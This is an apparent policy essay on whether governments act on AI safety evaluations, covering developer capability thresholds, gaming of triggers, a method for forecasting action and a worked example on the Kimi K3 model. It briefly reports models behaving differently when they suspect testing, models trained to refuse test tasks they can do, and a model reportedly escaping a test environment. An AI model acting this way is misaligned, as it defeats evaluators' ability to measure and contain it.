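The closest thing to prompt corrective action in AI is a developer's own policy. Several leading companies publish capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches them. For example, a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. In May 2025, without needing a decision from any public official, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold.

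These thresholds bind only the company, and only loosely. The developer chooses the test, runs it, judges the result and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 tightens this somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. But when a model crosses a company's threshold, no government has to act to protect hospitals, banks or others at risk.

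A government could attach its own trigger to the same finding. For instance, a ministry might agree in advance that if AISI finds a publicly available model able to take over a simulated company network, a fund will pay for urgent security repairs in hospitals. This is the Bangladeshi design, and it fits because even after a false alarm, the money would go to repairs that hospitals probably needed anyway. It would also have been a more useful response to the April results on Mythos Preview than a letter to business leaders.

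### Box-ticking and gaming

Critics say that a duty to respond produces letters rather than action. They are partly right, as Lakanal House and the coroners' lists suggest, and more warnings make the problem worse, because an office with hundreds of replies to write will start reusing the same text. But the remedy is fairly simple. A good rule requires the recipient to answer yes, partly or no, give dates, and send the reply to an expert who will say publicly whether it is good enough. Even a poor reply helps the person who sent the warning, because it shows that the warning arrived, names an office that dealt with it, and gives written reasons that an inquiry can judge without hindsight.

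The objection that fixed triggers can be gamed is harder to answer. A river's flow doesn't change to stay under a threshold, but a bank can put off admitting that a loan has gone bad, and its capital ratio comes from its own accounts. AI developers have even more room to do this, because they can test a model half-heartedly or train it to refuse test tasks it can still do. The model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did when AISI ran one. Scores can be too low even if nobody cheats deliberately, because a team that will lose months if a score is high has little reason to look for ways to raise it.

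Basing a rule on the amount of computing used in training avoids some of these problems. That amount is harder to fake, and a developer knows it before the model exists, so it can trigger a rule early, unlike bank capital, which changes late. But it is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing. A model below the threshold today may be more dangerous than one that was above it two years ago. A computing threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding who must run tests, which is how the EU and California use it, but poor for deciding which models to restrict.

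The most promising arrangement probably combines fixed triggers with an official's judgment. A fixed trigger can start cheap, reversible steps, such as an independent test or a fund for repairs, because a false alarm then costs little and a developer gains less by gaming the trigger. An official with a deadline and a duty to give reasons can decide on expensive steps, such as delaying a model. Regulators' experience with banks suggests that the official should have to explain inaction as well as action.

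Someone independent would still have to do the measuring. AISI has the staff but no right to access models, so a British trigger would depend on the consent of the companies it was meant to constrain. The EU's AI Office has had that right since August, but it has far fewer people to use it.

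## How to estimate whether a government will act on an AI evaluation

Few governments have tied AI evaluations to a deadline or an automatic step, so an outsider has to estimate case by case whether an evaluation will lead to action. The estimate needs to name a definite action, a date and a cause so that people can check it afterwards. For example, it could address whether the US Commerce Department will restrict a particular model by 1 October because of a particular test. Estimating whether a government will "respond" is too vague, because almost every government will do so if a letter of thanks counts.

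### Five questions

| Question | Evidence to look for | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the finding? | A named official who confirms having it and whose job covers the action | It is on a website, or only the testers' own department has it |
| Can they judge it, or do they trust someone who can? | Specialists in the office, or a summary in the official's own words that includes the awkward part | They repeat the headline, or want more data but can't say which result would change the decision |
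| What may they lawfully do? | A specific law or contract term, and an earlier use of it | The power belongs to another department |
| What would acting cost them? | Who would lose money, what ministers have promised, and whether a smaller step exists | They have been celebrating the developer, or their objection keeps changing |
| Who answers for inaction, and by when? | A name, a date, and someone outside the office who will check | Shared responsibility, a review with no end date, or an acting head |

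The table follows the order in which a warning meets each obstacle, but a reader short of time should start with the cost. In June 2026 senior American officials badly wanted Anthropic's models offline, and they succeeded by using a doubtful legal power. The Federal Reserve had all the power it needed over Silicon Valley Bank but took seven months to draft a letter.

Estimating a rough probability for each step helps, because the chance of action can be low even when most steps are likely. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the right official has the finding. If so, there is an 80% chance that the official believes it, then a 70% chance that the law allows action, and then a 40% chance that the official thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. The chance of action is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 21%. Perfect delivery would raise it only to 22%, so sending the report again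 would barely help. If a named person had to decide in public by a fixed date, the last probability might rise to 60%, which would raise the chance of action to 32%.

These inputs are guesses, so it helps to compare the result with measured rates. American cities kept about a quarter of the cheap changes they had tested themselves, and federal agencies carry out about three-quarters of the congressional auditor's recommendations within a few years. An estimate of 80% for a costly step that nobody is following up on is almost certainly too high.

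### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model and remove its safeguards. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

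In testing, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

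The testers called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and the simulated network had no active defenders. One success in ten is also compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The comparison with American models is less reassuring than it looks, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have safeguards on, so an attacker might get more help from the weaker Chinese model.

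Officials had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, so it was a little surprising that it published any in July. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had finished nine days earlier (CAISI (2026)), and the Kimi K3 report followed within a week. It is unclear who lifted the pause, or why. AISI's involvement can't be the whole reason, because CAISI produced the GLM-5.2 report alone.

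The most likely explanation is that officials objected less to reports on Chinese models. Under the administration's 2025 AI plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate", and Budd had cited that work when he asked the White House in June to let the centre publish. The result also suited the administration, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, posted that it showed Kimi K3 was still behind America's leading models. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing again by November.

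Suppose that on 23 July someone had to estimate whether this assessment would, within three weeks, lead the US government to bar American companies from hosting Kimi K3.

The finding clearly reached someone who could act on it, since Lutnick runs the department with that power. It is less clear that he took in all of it. His post was about who was ahead and did not mention the safeguards, which matter more than who is ahead to a hospital with old software.

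The department had legal ways to act. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a programme that lets it keep risky foreign technology out of American networks. It used the programme in June 2024 to ban the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 to ban a whole category, connected vehicles from Chinese and Russian suppliers. It could also have put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Neither measure can recall a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded.

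A ban would have had major drawbacks. Many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but pricier American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials had shelved earlier proposals because they might stifle innovation. David Sacks, who advises the White House from outside, argued that a ban would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic.

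Nobody was accountable for inaction. CAISI had just lost its director, and no rule required the department to decide by a set date.

A sensible estimate would have been perhaps one in twenty, even though the administration was hostile to Chinese developers and had moved within a day in June. According to Just Security, Washington was still weighing restrictions in August. Officials' public complaints were mostly about other issues. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips and of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on another model's answers. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over distillation. Neither complaint depended on the hacking tests. One correct forecast is weak evidence for the method, especially when the forecast was that nothing would happen.

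Not banning the model was probably correct as far as hacking goes. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that everyone outside the United States could still have used it, so a ban would have barely reduced the threat. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that prevents almost none of the loss is not worth much money, however likely the loss is. Officials could have made better use of the finding by giving weakly defended public bodies a deadline to repair their systems, which the testers thought the model could attack.

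On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. By then a security firm had reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, as it said models from several American companies had also done (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). The letter, on the website of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), quotes the finding about safeguards and asks for answers by 1 September to four questions:

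1. Why had the White House removed two CAISI directors, and why had CAISI taken down its testing agreements and stopped publishing reports?
2. How would the department prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of such models while CAISI had no permanent director?
4. Would CAISI test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The letter is a fairly good warning. It went to a person with the power to act, cited an official test and set a date. But Khanna chose the date himself, and a member of the minority party can't compel a cabinet secretary to reply. Much of the letter is also about propaganda and CAISI's staffing, so the department could have written a long answer that barely mentioned hacking.

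Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had forced Mythos 5 and one other model offline in June, and within five months anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

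### How the predictions have done

The older cases suggested several predictions about AI, and the American and British records of 2026 allow a first, rough score.

| Prediction | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who can't judge a test will judge the messenger | Held. A call from Amazon's chief executive got further than CAISI's tests | Held. Ministers listened to an institute inside government |
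| Officials prefer steps close to what they already do | Held. The ban used a kind of letter that the Commerce Department often sends | Held. Ministers sent advice |
| Buyers rarely drop a model because a test found it dangerous | Held so far. Agencies dropped Anthropic over a contract dispute | No clear case |
| Governments act readily only when they give up little | Mixed. Officials pulled a leading American company's models, then restored them within weeks | Held. There were no new binding rules by December |
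| Governments move slowly, above all when nobody is answerable | Failed | Failed for advice, held for rules |

The section on Grenfell was far off about speed. It predicted delay unless someone had been made responsible beforehand, but the Commerce Department acted one day after the call, with nobody formally in charge. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that it was the first known time the government had told a leading AI company to shut its models off. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* records that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, so the episode lasted less than three weeks. British ministers also acted quickly, writing to business leaders eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

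The prediction was wrong partly because it was based on disasters such as Madoff, Grenfell and Silicon Valley Bank. People study these cases because officials were too slow, so the cases are a poor sample for estimating how fast governments usually act. This sample leaves out faster responses, such as the 1976 swine flu programme, which President Ford announced within weeks.

A better prediction is that governments move fast when one official can act alone on a target the government has power over. Lutnick only had to send one letter to one American company that could switch off its models. Britain's cyber security bill needed Parliament's approval and was still not law two years after ministers announced it. In this comparison, the American models went offline in a day while the Chinese one remained available, which contradicts the earlier guess that governments would find it easier to restrict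 a foreign model than a domestic one.

### Where the older cases may mislead

AI findings go out of date much faster than findings about cladding or bank deposits. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about half in 90 days and almost triples in seven months. The US transport department has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation, and the Federal Reserve spent seven months on its unfinished agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. A response rate measured over several years, like the congressional auditor's, is therefore weak evidence of whether a government will act while a result still describes the models in use.

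Evaluators also need developers' cooperation. As ABC News points out, the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls itself, shares the data and sets standards. But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and other governments can interfere. In October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had since withdrawn the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). This makes it more likely than it first seemed that Anthropic refused to hand over Mythos 5.1 in September because of American pressure. Testers need no permission once a model's weights are public, so governments may end up publishing more about Chinese models than about the stronger American ones.

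Historians could reconstruct the older failures because inquiries opened the files, but much of the American record on AI is closed. As of September, the White House had still not released its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn, the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy can lead outsiders to underestimate or overestimate a test's influence, because a government may have acted on a classified result they never hear of, or may credit a test for a decision it made for other reasons.

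Governments are buying and promoting the technology they are supposed to judge. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in early 2025 that the future would be won by building, not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios. Transformer notes that CAISI sits in a department whose main mission is economic growth, and that some in Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State departments for that reason. Orange County also depended on returns from investments it was supposed to be careful about, but it was not racing a rival. Lutnick's post about Kimi K3 treated a safety assessment as a ranking, and officials who read tests that way will probably miss the danger.

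### How much evidence should a government require?

Officials who decline to act often say the evidence is not strong enough yet. This may be an excuse, but it reflects a real disagreement.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma* for governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

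*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof is itself biased, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and because researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than new or diffuse ones. It adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for them. The historical analogy is the weak point. Tobacco companies were wrong, but people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, and historians rarely write about those cases.

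The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, takes a middle position. It counts modelling and experience with other technologies as good evidence, along with harms that have already happened. It gives the example that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage. The report recommended transparency, outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and California's SB 53 adopted several of these ideas. The nuclear example fits AI imperfectly, because physicists had a theory that let them estimate roughly how big the explosion would be, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

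Those who would rather wait also have good examples. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that when experts disagree this much, governments should favour steps that help society withstand many possible harms. They think restricting who may have powerful AI could make matters worse by concentrating it in a few hands, a worry Sacks also raised about a ban on Chinese models. The ban on Fable 5 supports their caution because it also cut off companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their systems.

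The two camps agree more about gathering evidence than about restricting models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in reducing the uncertainty, and requiring developers to report incidents costs little even if the danger turns out to be small. So an official who opposes restrictions because the evidence is thin, and also opposes testing and disclosure, has a position neither camp would defend. This suggests that cost is the real obstacle.

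The remaining disagreement is about expensive steps, and it depends on whether waiting would close off an option. A government can lift a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't take back published weights. For hacking, the choice is easier because the abilities of the best closed models indicate what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Open-weight models still trail them by roughly the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July. When testers find that a closed model can take over a small company's network, a government already has a fair idea of what anyone will be able to download within months, and it needs no further evidence to start fixing hospitals' computer security.
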